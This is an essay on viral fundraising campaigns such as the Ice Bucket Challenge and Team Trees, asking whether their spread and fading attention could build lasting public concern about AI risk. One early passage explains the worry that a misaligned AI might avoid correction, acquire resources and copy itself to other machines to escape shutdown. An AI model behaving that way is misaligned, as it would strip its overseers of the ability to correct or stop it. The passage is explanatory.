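# Can Viral Fundraising Campaigns Build Lasting Public Concern About AI Risk?

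## What viral campaigns are and what lasting concern would mean

A viral campaign is a drive for a cause, spread mainly by participants passing it on to people they know. The best-known example is the Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014, in which millions of people poured ice water over their heads and raised money to fight a rare, fatal nerve disease. Such a campaign can reach much of a country within weeks, at very little cost to the charity it benefits.

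People who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe have their own reason to study these campaigns. Only governments can deliver much of what they want, such as limits on the most powerful systems or a treaty between the countries that build them. Several groups have concluded that governments won't act until voters push them. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that popular YouTube creators promote, calls for a global slowdown of AI development and warns that "governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares." Ekō says it hopes its rival petition, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), will become the "largest public campaign on AI in history" and give lawmakers a mandate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up content creators to warn the public.

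Charity drives have raised large sums in a summer. Could the same methods produce worry about AI that is still there a year later and changes what governments do?

### The Ice Bucket Challenge and Team Trees

Professional golfers were already dousing themselves with ice water in June 2014, before the dare was linked to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, or Lou Gehrig's disease). According to Slate's *Who Invented the Ice Bucket Challenge* (2014), Chris Kennedy, a golfer on a minor-league circuit in Florida, first made that link on 14 July. He challenged Jeanette Senerchia, a relative by marriage whose husband had ALS. According to The ALS Association, the US charity that gained most from the campaign, she filmed herself and passed the dare to three friends. From her town it spread to Pat Quinn and then to Pete Frates, two young men with the disease, who passed it to their own friends and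 followers. The usual rules gave a person 24 hours to either tip a bucket of ice water over their head on camera or donate. Anyone who took the soaking then publicly named three more people to go next, a way of spreading called nomination. Many soaked themselves and donated as well. The campaign peaked in August, when the Association took in $11.5 million in 24 hours, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What to Do With a Winner* (2015). East Idaho News' *Facebook Says 17 Million Ice Bucket Challenge Videos Shared This Summer* (2014) reports that the Association raised $100.9 million between 29 July and 29 August, compared with $2.8 million in the same weeks of 2013. In all, donors gave $115 million to the Association, which had been running on a budget of $20 million, and $220 million to the cause worldwide.

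Tree-planting drives have raised large sums with a simpler offer. The YouTubers Jimmy Donaldson (known as MrBeast) and Mark Rober launched Team Trees in October 2019. Each dollar paid for one tree, and donations passed the $20 million target before the end of the year.

Rober, whose channel now has 83 million subscribers, is also among the creators backing Team Human. The charity drives and the AI petition therefore share people as well as methods.

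### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet tell from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike its training, so training could produce a system that pursues a goal they did not intend. Whatever the goal, the system will usually be better able to achieve it if it keeps running, avoids correction and gains money, computers and access. People can switch off a weak system of this kind, but the fear is that one that plans better than they do could copy itself to other machines and become impossible to stop. Even an AI system that follows instructions could lead to catastrophe if someone used it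 to design a pathogen that causes a pandemic.

People disagree about how likely any of this is. The signatories of the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto, the president of the AI company Anthropic and the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind. Groups well outside the industry, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which lists self-replication and resistance to shutdown among the features to fear. But The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity.

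Three months later, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, because a person can think catastrophe is not imminent and still want a way to slow AI down.

The explanation is long, whereas a spectator could join the Ice Bucket Challenge without following any argument. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years, launched an advertising campaign on extinction risk. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the advertisement neither defined "superintelligence" nor gave any reason to connect it with extinction. This is one reader's reaction, and another replied that the advertisement seemed fine because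 plenty of people already know the idea. Still, the objection shows how much a short video on this subject has to explain.

### Reach, money, concern, salience and policy

Someone who says a campaign "worked" may mean any of five things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

Reach is the number of people who come across the campaign, and even this is harder to measure than the headlines suggest. Facebook (2014) counted more than 17 million videos "related to" the Ice Bucket Challenge between 1 June and 1 September, with 10 billion views by more than 440 million people. The ALS Association's *ALS Ice Bucket Challenge Year-End Update* instead gives 17 million as the number of people who uploaded videos. In 2015, an officer of the charity told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he was working from an estimate of 5 million participants, apparently in the United States alone.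 The "300M+ subscribers" that Team Human advertises calls for the same caution, because it adds up the audiences of many channels. Someone who follows six of them is counted six times, and a subscriber may never have seen the petition.

Donated money remains useful after public attention fades. Fortune (2016) reported the ALS Association's statement that funding from the 2014 Ice Bucket Challenge had helped researchers discover NEK1, a gene that contributes to the disease. Even so, the sum was small relative to the goal. Lance Slaughter, an executive at the Association, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that bringing one drug to market can cost $2 billion, so the charity would need 10 to 20 ice-bucket challenges to deliver on the promise of the first. For a campaign that seeks legislation, the advantage of having money that lasts mostly disappears. Donations can pay for organisers and lobbyists,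 but a campaign cannot save voters' anger for a bill that comes up eighteen months later.

Concern is how worried people say they are about a problem when asked about it directly. Salience is how high they rank it against other problems when choosing what matters most or how to vote. People can easily be very worried about a problem that has little effect on their vote. Suppose a pollster asks a voter named Maria how worried she is that AI could escape human control. She has seen the videos and finds them convincing, so she answers "very worried". The pollster then asks her to rank five issues by how much they will affect her vote. She answers just as honestly and puts AI fifth, because her rent has gone up twice in a year, her father is waiting for an operation, her son's school is losing teachers and someone has broken into her car. If 700 of the 1,000 voters in her town are like Maria,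 a newspaper can accurately report that 70% of them are very worried about AI, while a candidate who ignores the subject loses hardly any of their votes.

A campaign could therefore raise concern from 70% to 80% without affecting the election, or affect it a great deal by persuading 50 of those 700 people to vote on the issue, even if overall concern stayed flat. Some organisers are pursuing the second outcome. *Announcing Humans in Control* introduces a US grassroots group, founded in January 2026, which aims at "making AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election." Its organisers describe political will as the main bottleneck, and they plan to send volunteers to events during the presidential primaries, when candidates are still working out their positions. This strategy aims to increase the issue's salience, so a poll that asks only how worried people are could fail to detect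 its success.

Policy, meaning the laws, rules and treaties that governments adopt and enforce, does not automatically follow from public worry either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts public concern about AI with a legislative record it describes as slow and in places moving backwards: US federal policy removed barriers for industry, Britain's AI bill stalled, and the European Union delayed and slimmed down key provisions of its AI Act. Lobbying or economic rivalry may explain this record as much as low salience does.

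Any of these effects can fade, so each should be reported with the date it was measured. An effect is durable if researchers can still measure it in the same population a year or more after the campaign ended. A survey three weeks after a viral video is too early to show durability, because it mostly captures people who still remember the video. A survey of petition signers, however long afterwards, leaves out everyone who didn't sign, so it cannot show that opinion changed across the country as a whole.

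### A formula for lasting effect

A simple product connects reach to results:

**lasting effect = people reached × share who act × share who stay × effect per person who stays**

"Act" can mean donating, signing or calling a legislator. "Stay" means still doing something for the cause a year later. The table shows three invented campaigns, each meant to get people to call their representatives.

| Campaign | People reached | Share who act | Share who stay | Still active after a year | Calls per person per year | Calls per year |
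|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 2% | 10% | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| B | 100 million | 2% | 1% | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| C | 1 million | 5% | 40% | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |

Campaign B reached ten times as many people as Campaign A but kept a tenth of the share, so both kept the same number of people. Campaign C also kept that number, with a hundredth of B's audience. Newspapers would have covered B widely, but hardly anyone outside C's audience would have noticed C.

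Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. Reach is limited by the size of the population. A campaign that already keeps half of its participants can at best double that share, while one that keeps 1% could in principle do a hundred times better with the same number of views. The terms also affect one another. Making the act easier, such as asking for one click instead of a phone call, will probably raise the share who act, but it may also bring in people who were never going to stay.

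In 2014, 440 million people viewed Ice Bucket Challenge videos on Facebook, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the ALS Association gained 2.5 million new donors, equal to about 0.6% of those viewers. Of these donors, 600,000 (24%) asked the Association to stay in touch, or roughly one for every 730 viewers. The comparison is rough because the audience was worldwide and nearly half the money went to other organisations. Asking for emails is also a much weaker sign of lasting concern than giving again. Still, this was about as successful as a viral campaign has ever been, and more than 99% of its audience did not become new donors to the Association.

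The last term, effect per person, is the hardest to quantify when the goal is policy. It depends partly on where people live. Ten thousand signatures spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives come to about 23 per member, which an office can ignore, but ten thousand from one district would be hard to ignore. Team Human asks signatories for a postal code so it can send each signature to the right representative. *Announcing Humans in Control* puts more weight on the term before it. Its organisers write that people have shown they are willing to take part, but that it is too early to answer the more important questions of whether volunteers stay, take on responsibility and build teams that can continue without close direction from staff.

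The formula counts only people who took part, which is a large gap. A legislator who never signed anything may still change position after noticing how many constituents did, and a journalist may start covering the subject. After the summer of 2014, the Muscular Dystrophy Association, a separate charity, ended its long-running annual telethon and gave the Ice Bucket Challenge as a reason to rethink how it reached the public. A loud campaign can also hurt its cause if it leads the industry it targets to spend more on lobbying. When the goal is laws more than donations, these effects on outsiders could be larger than everything the formula counts.

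## How a challenge spreads from friend to friend

The ALS Association did not plan the Ice Bucket Challenge and never gave out instructions for it, as Gualtieri noted in *The ALS ice bucket challenge* (2014). Its reach therefore depended on how participants passed it on to one another.

### One nomination, step by step

Suppose Priya posts her video and names three people in it, including her friend Daniel. People can scroll past a general appeal for ALS research without anyone noticing, and assume that somebody else will give. But Priya has asked Daniel by name in front of mutual friends, who will see if he does nothing.

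The 24-hour deadline stops Daniel from putting the challenge off until everyone has forgotten it, because others will see if he hasn't done it by Sunday. Gualtieri, who taught a course on health campaigns at Tufts University, lists the short deadline among the reasons the challenge took off.

The act needs only a bucket, some ice and a phone. Gualtieri adds that it was cheap and low-risk, that people of all ages could do it, and that hot weather made it fun. It is also slightly undignified, which gives Daniel's friends a reason to watch.

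If Daniel hates the idea, he can donate instead. Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, see this option as a way for nominees to save face, because it lets them meet the obligation without getting soaked. President Barack Obama declined the bucket and gave $100. The charity still receives money, but a nominee who donates quietly names nobody, so that branch of the chain ends.

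If Daniel does take the soaking, he names three more people, so his video both answers Priya and invites others. Many people don't name anyone. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How Information Diffuse in Nomination Network?*, studied a relay on the Chinese platform Weibo in February 2020, in which people posted handwritten messages of support for Wuhan and tagged friends to do the same. They collected 13,740 posts from verified accounts, and 4,532 were left after they removed duplicates and posts that named nobody. Many of these accounts belonged to celebrities, fan clubs and marketers, so ordinary users may have behaved differently.

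### Four ways of spreading on Facebook

Cheng and colleagues, four of whom worked at Facebook, compared nomination with other ways an idea can spread. They traced 98 large cascades on the site between mid-2014 and early 2016, each a chain of posts in which participants picked up the idea from earlier ones. The cascades produced more than 117 million posts, which over 200 million people saw.

The cascades spread in four ways. In simple resharing, a person taps a button to pass on a photo, video or link, and the post soon disappears down the page. In other cascades, people put frames around their profile pictures, for example to support a sports team. Adding a frame takes as little effort as resharing, but the frame stays visible, so friends can see who has one and who hasn't. The Ice Bucket Challenge spread by nomination. In volunteering, a participant asks who would like to join and gives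 each volunteer a task. In one music game, anyone who "liked" a post got a letter of the alphabet and had to post a song by an artist whose name began with it.

| Way of spreading | Cascades studied | Exposures per participant | Average delay before the next person joins | Shares from the best-connected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resharing | 34 | 79.2 | 23 seconds | 13.7% |
| Profile-picture frames | 56 | 160 | 2.6 minutes | 37.3% |
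| Nomination | 5 | 5.84 | 12.3 hours | 3.3% |
| Volunteering | 3 | 51.7 | 3.6 hours | 7.6% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences to two opposing factors, the effort of taking part and the social penalty for staying out. Effort slows a cascade. Filming a soaking takes half a day to arrange, while a reshare takes seconds. But when refusing is embarrassing, a much larger share of people who see the invitation accept it. Resharing needed almost 14 times as many exposures as nomination to gain one participant.

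Despite this, the reproduction number, which is the average number of new participants each participant brings in, was close to 1.8 for all the cascades. A nomination reaches far fewer people than a reshared post but gives them a much stronger reason to respond, and in the cascades that grew large, these two differences roughly cancelled out.

A new campaign can't assume it will reach 1.8, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately studied successful cascades, so their sample left out dares that only a few people took up. Only five of the 98 cascades used nomination. Gualtieri was already listing imitators of the Ice Bucket Challenge in September 2014, including a pie-in-the-face challenge for suicide prevention, but a sample of successes can't show how such imitators usually fare.

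The calculation also leaves out participants who recruited nobody, which makes the average much higher. In a finished cascade that began with one person, everyone else has exactly one recruiter, so the average over all participants is just under one, however large the cascade grew. If the average among those who recruited somebody was 1.8, then about 44% of participants recruited no one.

### Friends and celebrities

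In the nomination cascades that Cheng and colleagues studied, the best-connected 1% of people accounted for only about 3% of shares. People linked by a nomination had an average of 58 friends in common, twice as many as people linked by resharing. Still, according to Gualtieri, Facebook credited public figures with a substantial part of the activity around the Ice Bucket Challenge, and a video of Bill Gates soaking himself had more than 19 million views.

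In *Social Influence in the Concurrent Diffusion of Information and Behaviors in Online Social Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2015) distinguished between tweeting about the challenge and taking part in it. They collected 13.95 million tweets about the challenge, had people label 7,000 of them by hand, and trained a program on those labels to recognise tweets from people who had taken part. Excluding retweets, only 22% of the tweets came from people who had evidently done the challenge.

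They then followed two random samples of about 6,100 users each, hour by hour, for the two weeks around the peak. Users were more likely to take part when more of their mutual contacts (people who follow each other) had done so, and when more of those contacts had challenged them by name. Users talked about the challenge more when accounts they followed that did not follow them back, often celebrities, posted more about it. Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant link between such accounts taking the challenge and users taking it, and they conclude that campaigners should be cautious about relying on influencers.

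That conclusion is a bit stronger than the data support. A one-standard-deviation rise in direct challenges from friends was associated with an 11% higher chance of taking part in one sample and 23% in the other. For challenges from accounts that did not follow the person back, the figures were 12% and 18%, which are similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance. Each sample contained only about 320 people who took the challenge, so a celebrity effect could easily have gone undetected. Friends also tend to resemble each other, so some would have joined in without any influence, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause.

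The evidence that friends help a challenge spread is still stronger than the evidence that celebrities do. This matters for Team Human's petition, which popular creators promote to their own subscribers. Such promotion is closer to broadcasting than to nominating a friend, and subscribers can ignore it without losing standing with anyone.

### From one person to 17 million

Small numbers of recruits add up quickly. If each participant brings in R others, the total after *n* rounds, counting the first person as round one, is:

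**total participants = (Rⁿ − 1) ÷ (R − 1)**

With R at 1.8, the total is about 450 people after ten rounds and 160,000 after twenty. After 28 rounds, which take two weeks at 12.3 hours each, it is 17.6 million, close to the 17 million videos that Facebook counted. Almost half of those people join in the last round, which is why a challenge can seem to appear suddenly.

The real challenge took longer than calculated, with seven weeks between 14 July, when Chris Kennedy linked the dare to ALS, and Facebook's count on 1 September. One reason is that the calculation gives every participant 1.8 recruits, but that average covered only the participants who recruited someone. The delay it assumes may also be too short. In *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion*, Kucharski (2016) fitted a standard infectious disease model to British Google searches for four nomination games.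 For the Ice Bucket Challenge, he estimated a reproduction number of 1.93 and about two days per round. He also cites an earlier study that traced the nominations of 99 celebrities and found 1.43 recruits each, with 2.1 days per round.

| Estimate | New participants each | Time per round | Rounds to reach 17 million | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Facebook cascades | 1.8 | 12.3 hours | 28 | 2 weeks |
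| Kucharski, British searches | 1.93 | 2 days | 25 | 7 weeks |
| Celebrity nominations | 1.43 | 2.1 days | 44 | 13 weeks |

The middle row matches the actual dates partly by luck, because the calculation assumes that growth never slows, and it slowed a lot. According to TIME's *This Is How Many Ice Bucket Challenge Videos People Have Posted* (2014), Facebook had 1.2 million videos of the challenge on 13 August and 2.4 million five days later. Growing from one video on 14 July to 1.2 million takes about 20 doublings in 30 days, while growing from there to 17 million takes fewer than four doublings in the next 19 days. Starting from one video is a simplification, since golfers were already posting videos in June. But even if 1,000 videos existed in mid-July, the doubling time lengthened from about three days to five.

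A chain can also die out early. Priya's three nominees might all refuse, even in a game where people recruit 1.8 others on average. Kucharski estimates only 48% to 60% of first participants in such games would set off a large outbreak. He gets this from the formula 1 − 1/R, which fits a game where a few people recruit many others and many recruit none. The Poisson distribution he names spreads recruits more evenly and would give 77% to 89%. Many participants in the Weibo relay named nobody, which suggests the lower range is more realistic.

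Organisers can deal with this kind of bad luck by starting more chains. If each has an even chance of dying out, ten independent chains will all fail about once in a thousand tries. But more starts don't help much if R is below one. At an R of 0.9, each starter leads to an average of ten participants in total, including themselves. A thousand starters would therefore produce about 10,000 videos, which is a decent campaign but far from a viral one.

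### Why the growth has to stop

Each round of a challenge leaves fewer willing people who haven't yet taken part, because those who have done it once rarely want to do it again. Kucharski made this point in *Down in one* (2014), an article about Neknominate, an online dare in which people filmed themselves downing a drink and nominated friends to do the same. Without that limit, if each drinker recruited two more within a day, everyone on Earth would have played within 32 days.

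Suppose every participant names three people, and 60% of those who haven't done it yet accept. At first, each participant brings in 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 new ones. Once 44% of the willing have taken part, only 56% of nominations reach someone new, so each participant brings in about one more (3 × 0.6 × 0.56). From then on, each round is smaller than the one before. When 70% have taken part, each participant brings in only about 0.5 new participants, and the challenge is nearly over.

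So growth ends well before everybody has joined in. Gualtieri's students had all heard of the Ice Bucket Challenge when they discussed it in class, and about half had done it. That is one class at one university, but a student there who nominated three classmates would have wasted one or two nominations on people who had already taken part. In Kucharski's fitted model of Britain, the reproduction number fell below one within a week or two of the start of each outbreak.

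Close friends find it hard to refuse each other's nominations, but they also have friends in common and often name the same person. They therefore use up the pool of nominees faster than in Kucharski's simple model, which chooses nominees at random. A challenge can keep going by spreading to a new town, school or country, where the pool is still full. Facebook's maps show the Ice Bucket Challenge centred on Boston, where Pete Frates had played college baseball, and by mid-August it had reached almost every country.

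The pattern is regular enough to forecast. In *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, Sprague and House (2017) fitted a model to searches for Neknominate, a drinking game, and used it early in the Ice Bucket Challenge to predict how interest in the challenge would develop. Their prediction, which they posted publicly, gave the right peak week and roughly the right duration. The drinking game and the charity drive had the same rules and rose and fell on similar schedules, which suggests that the rules affected the timing more than the charitable cause did.

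Their model may predict the curve well, but its explanation for the pattern is less certain. In the model, people join only after several of their contacts have. But Cheng and colleagues found that in all but one of the nomination cascades they studied, people were less likely to join after seeing the challenge twice than after seeing it once, perhaps because the keenest nominees respond straight away.

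### What the videos left out

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, proposed a broader set of criteria, called SMART, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *The Surprisingly Short Life of Viral Social Movements*. In his view, a successful campaign uses social influence (S), gives people a moral reason to act (M), provokes a strong emotion, or affective reaction (AR), and turns the excitement into lasting real-world help (T).

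The Ice Bucket Challenge met most of these criteria. Nomination supplied the social influence, and few people doubt that it is right to help patients with a fatal disease. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the work, recognisable patients such as the physicist Stephen Hawking also helped people relate to the cause. In the same account, van der Linden gives climate change as an example of a cause that meets almost none of the criteria. It often fails to stir strong emotion, and he thinks most people do not treat it as a basic moral issue.

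He drew up the criteria by looking back at campaigns that had already gone viral, including a Facebook drive to sign up organ donors. This leaves the same gap as in the study of Facebook cascades, because plenty of failed campaigns may also have had a moral cause, emotional videos and social pressure. By his own account, the Ice Bucket Challenge did badly on the fourth criterion, translation into lasting help, so that criterion cannot be a requirement for going viral. The first three criteria are better read as a guess about what makes a campaign spread, and the fourth as what a charity hopes to get out of it.

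The dare spread more reliably than any mention of the disease or of donating. RJMetrics, a data-analysis company, examined 1,500 randomly chosen YouTube videos of the challenge. About one in four did not mention ALS, and only one in five mentioned a donation. Some people surely gave without saying so on camera, so the donation figure is a poor guide to how many donated. The failure to mention ALS is more worrying for anyone with a message to spread, because naming the disease takes only a second.

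People leave the cause out of their videos because the rules don't enforce mentioning it. Daniel has to pour the water, or Priya will say he hasn't done the challenge, and he has to name people, or the chain stops with him. Nothing happens if he forgets to say what the challenge is for. Once enough videos leave the cause out, some nominees will copy a version that never contained it. Van der Linden reports that participants who mentioned ALS were five times as likely to donate as those who did not. People who already cared were probably more likely to do both, so getting everyone to mention ALS would not multiply donations by five. But a campaign that depends on its audience understanding something, as a warning about AI does, would have to make the explanation a required part of the challenge.

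### Why refusing must look bad

This pressure depends on what other people think of a refusal. Cheng and colleagues argue that a nominee loses face only where there is "perceived widespread agreement on desirability of the behavior". Hardly anyone opposes fighting ALS, so Daniel has no respectable reason to ignore Priya. If she had dared him to support one side in a dispute over taxes, he could have said he disagreed, and some of their friends would have thought better of him for it.

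The agreement probably only has to hold among the people watching. That would explain Neknominate, an apparent counterexample. It served no good cause, and newspapers linked it to several deaths, yet Kucharski estimates that it had the same reproduction number as the Ice Bucket Challenge, 1.93. A student whose friends all thought the game was funny lost face by refusing, whatever the newspapers wrote. By the same reasoning, a divisive cause could spread quickly through a like-minded circle and stop there, having reached mainly people who already agreed.

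People may be less likely to take part when they have a good excuse. Zhao and colleagues ranked California twelfth among the states for the share of internet users who tweeted about the challenge, but second from last for the share of those users who took part. They suspect the reason was the record drought of 2014, which made it respectable to object to wasting water. But participation varied only modestly between states, from 10% to 14.2%, and other differences could explain the gap.

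When acceptance is near the threshold, a small drop can stop a challenge from spreading. If every participant names three people, the reproduction number is above one only when more than a third of nominees accept. A challenge that 40% accept grows until few people are left to nominate, while one that 30% accept dies out, even though the two would look almost equally popular to participants.

The nominator risks embarrassment too. If Daniel ignores the dare, Priya looks like someone whose friends don't care what she asks, and Cheng and colleagues think this risk is why large nomination cascades are so rare. If her three nominees decide independently, all of them would refuse about 6% of the time when the acceptance rate is 60%, and about 34% of the time when it is 30%. Participants who expect to be refused will hesitate to nominate anyone, so a contested cause gets both fewer acceptances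 and fewer nominators. If acceptance fell to 30% and half the participants nominated no one, the reproduction number would drop from 1.8 to 0.45, and each starting video would lead, on average, to fewer than one more.

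## How quickly public attention fades

Once the Ice Bucket Challenge ran short of people to nominate, fewer new videos appeared each day, and viewers and journalists had less reason to think about ALS. The attention spike (a sharp rise in searches, views and news coverage) soon ended. A campaign that wants new laws needs to know how long a spike lasts and whether interest stays higher afterwards than it was before.

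### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs wrote the best-known account of fading public interest decades before social media. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that American interest in most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular pattern, the issue-attention cycle, which has little to do with whether the problem itself is getting better or worse. He described five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in this order:

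1. **Pre-problem.** Something is badly wrong, and experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, wake the public up. People are frightened and also confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a real solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups, often because millions benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but drivers want to keep driving.
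4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought problems that go through the cycle generally share three features to some degree. First, most people don't suffer from them (usually under 15% of the population does). Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is, as when television had no more riots to show.

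ALS only partly fits Downs's account. Few people have the disease and it rarely makes the news, but nobody benefits from it, and participants in the challenge had to do little more than get soaked or donate. So interest can't have collapsed because people realized what they would have to give up for a solution. Limits on AI fit better, because people who use or profit from AI systems would have to make some of the sacrifices.

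His essay is less pessimistic than its reputation suggests. He claimed that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always" get more attention, effort and concern afterwards than problems the public has yet to discover. He also expected that the agencies and programmes governments create during the period of enthusiasm would outlast it.

### Cases that fit and cases that don't

Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) later looked for the cycle in 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and mid-1982, counting each time the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times, with public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s and welfare in the 1960s.

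To test Downs's claim about what remains after attention fades, they compared activity before and after the peak in five areas and found it was 66% higher afterwards on average. Their counts support this for defence, international affairs and welfare, but are less convincing for transportation and education. Adjusting for the unequal lengths of the periods, transportation had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and 1.8 a year after it. Education was busiest in the last period they covered, so there is no later period to compare.

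Peters and Hogwood also used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public interest and government reorganisation peaked in the same decade. In four, reorganisation peaked a decade later, and in welfare it peaked first. This pattern is consistent with governments responding to voters, but measuring by decade can't show which came first in the seven areas where the peaks coincided. Peters and Hogwood add that wars and similar crises don't follow the cycle, because the public could not simply lose interest in an event like the Second World War.

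Pollution, the problem Downs wrote his essay about, is a more revealing test because pollsters asked about it in two ways. Resources for the Future, a US research institute, reviewed the surveys in the late 1970s. One question asked Americans which three of ten problems most needed the government's attention. The share who chose air and water pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day. Mentions of pollution then fell sharply in surveys that asked people to name the biggest problems themselves, much as Downs had predicted.

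But when the Harris polling company asked directly about air pollution, the share of respondents calling it "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976. Pollution had become less salient while concern about it nearly doubled. The Harris figures start three years after Earth Day, so they can't show how much of the later concern the events of 1970 caused.

Fear of terrorism followed a similar pattern. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank, 58% of Americans were very or somewhat worried just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that they or a relative might become a victim. That figure fell to around 40% by the end of the year and stayed there for about 15 years. Yet the share naming terrorism as the country's most important problem has not been above 20% since 2002. Petersen argues in *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle* that the cycle applies to terrorism with minor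 changes. Whether it applies depends on the measure, since terrorism's ranking among national problems fell much as Downs would expect, but personal worry stopped falling after a few months.

After 2001, new attacks in Madrid, London and Paris kept reviving fear of terrorism. No similar events brought ALS back into the news after the Ice Bucket Challenge, so the fact that fear of terrorism lasted is weak evidence that concern would last after a viral campaign.

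### Attention to ALS after August 2014

In a Scientific American article, van der Linden, who proposed the SMART criteria, charts Google searches for "Ice Bucket Challenge" and "What is ALS?" along with visits to the main Wikipedia page on the disease. Visits peaked at 436,000 in a single day during the campaign. Searches and visits then quickly returned to their earlier levels.

By contrast, *Insights and Strategies to Revive Brachytherapy Using Social Media*, an article about publicity for a form of radiotherapy, lists the Ice Bucket Challenge among campaigns with both short-term and long-term effects. Its Google Trends analysis showed that searches for "ALS" had risen every August since 2014. Supporters repeat the challenge each August.

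Both descriptions can be accurate. Google Trends shows search volume relative to the highest point on the graph, so a modest yearly rise barely shows next to the summer of 2014. Interest can also return to normal by October and rise again the following August. Still, a small yearly bump is much less than a lasting rise in attention.

### Half-life

Van der Linden borrows a term from physics and writes of the short "half-life" of viral altruism, though he doesn't calculate one. A half-life is the time it takes for a quantity to fall by half. If attention always takes the same time to halve, then:

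**A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h)**

Here A₀ is attention at the peak, *t* is the time since the peak and *h* is the half-life. A(t) is best read as attention above the normal level, because a page that had readers before the campaign will still have some afterwards.

If all 436,000 visits at the Wikipedia peak were extra and the half-life was three days, there would be 218,000 extra visits a day three days after the peak and 109,000 after six days. After 30 days, or ten half-lives, there would be about 430.

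Under this formula, a bigger peak also prolongs attention only slightly. Suppose newspapers keep writing about ALS only while the page gets at least 10,000 extra visits a day. With these numbers, coverage would last about 16 days. Doubling the peak to 872,000 would add exactly one half-life, extending coverage to about 19 days. Doubling the half-life to six days would extend it to about 33 days. When attention fades this quickly, no plausible peak would sustain it until a vote eighteen months away.

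Van der Linden describes a viral drive in which Facebook let users declare themselves organ donors on their profiles. Nearly 40,000 people registered online within two weeks, and more than 60% of all the registrations came in the first two days. If sign-ups fell by the same proportion each day, their half-life was roughly a day and a half at most. But the people who had already registered stayed on the register when new sign-ups slowed, so short-lived activity can have a lasting result.

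### Fast fading, then slow

A single half-life would take attention to practically zero, whereas real curves usually drop steeply and then flatten. Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2019. They suggested that people pay attention to something for two reasons: others are talking about it, and records of it exist, such as articles and books. Talk fades quickly and records fade slowly, but talk also creates new records. Their equation is:

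**S(t) = N ÷ (p + r − q) × [(p − q) × e^(−(p + r)t) + r × e^(−qt)]**

In the model, *N* is the attention at the start, all of it from talk. Talk fades at a continuous annual rate *p* and turns into records at a rate *r*, and the records lose attention at a rate *q*. With invented values of 0.5 for *p*, 0.1 for *r* and 0.03 for *q*, attention falls from 100 to 19 in the first five years, then only to 13 in the next five. Doubling *r* raises the ten-year figure from 13 to 22. If the model is right, a campaign's long-term reach depends heavily on how much people write down while they are still talking about it.

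Candia and colleagues tested the curve on citations of physics papers and US patents, and on present-day online attention to songs, films and famous athletes from different periods. It fitted the citations better than two older formulas. They didn't measure talk and records separately, though, so the good fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. For songs and films, they looked only at titles that had been popular, such as songs that had reached the Billboard chart. They also measured attention over years, whereas an online challenge lasts weeks.

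Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, make the same objection about timescale and offer a daily version. They used views of 8,921 English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, deaths of notable people, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks, and followed each for up to 300 days. Their formula is:

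**S(t) = C₁ × e^(−βt) + C₂ × t^(−α)**

The first term represents people with a passing interest and the second represents those who stay interested, while C₁ and C₂ set the size of each group's contribution. With β at about 0.4 a day, the first term halves every 1.7 days. After 10 or 11 days, most of the remaining views come from the second term, where α is about 0.3. Each halving of that term takes ten times as long as the last, so views that halve between day 10 and day 100 would not halve again until day 1,000, well beyond the period studied.

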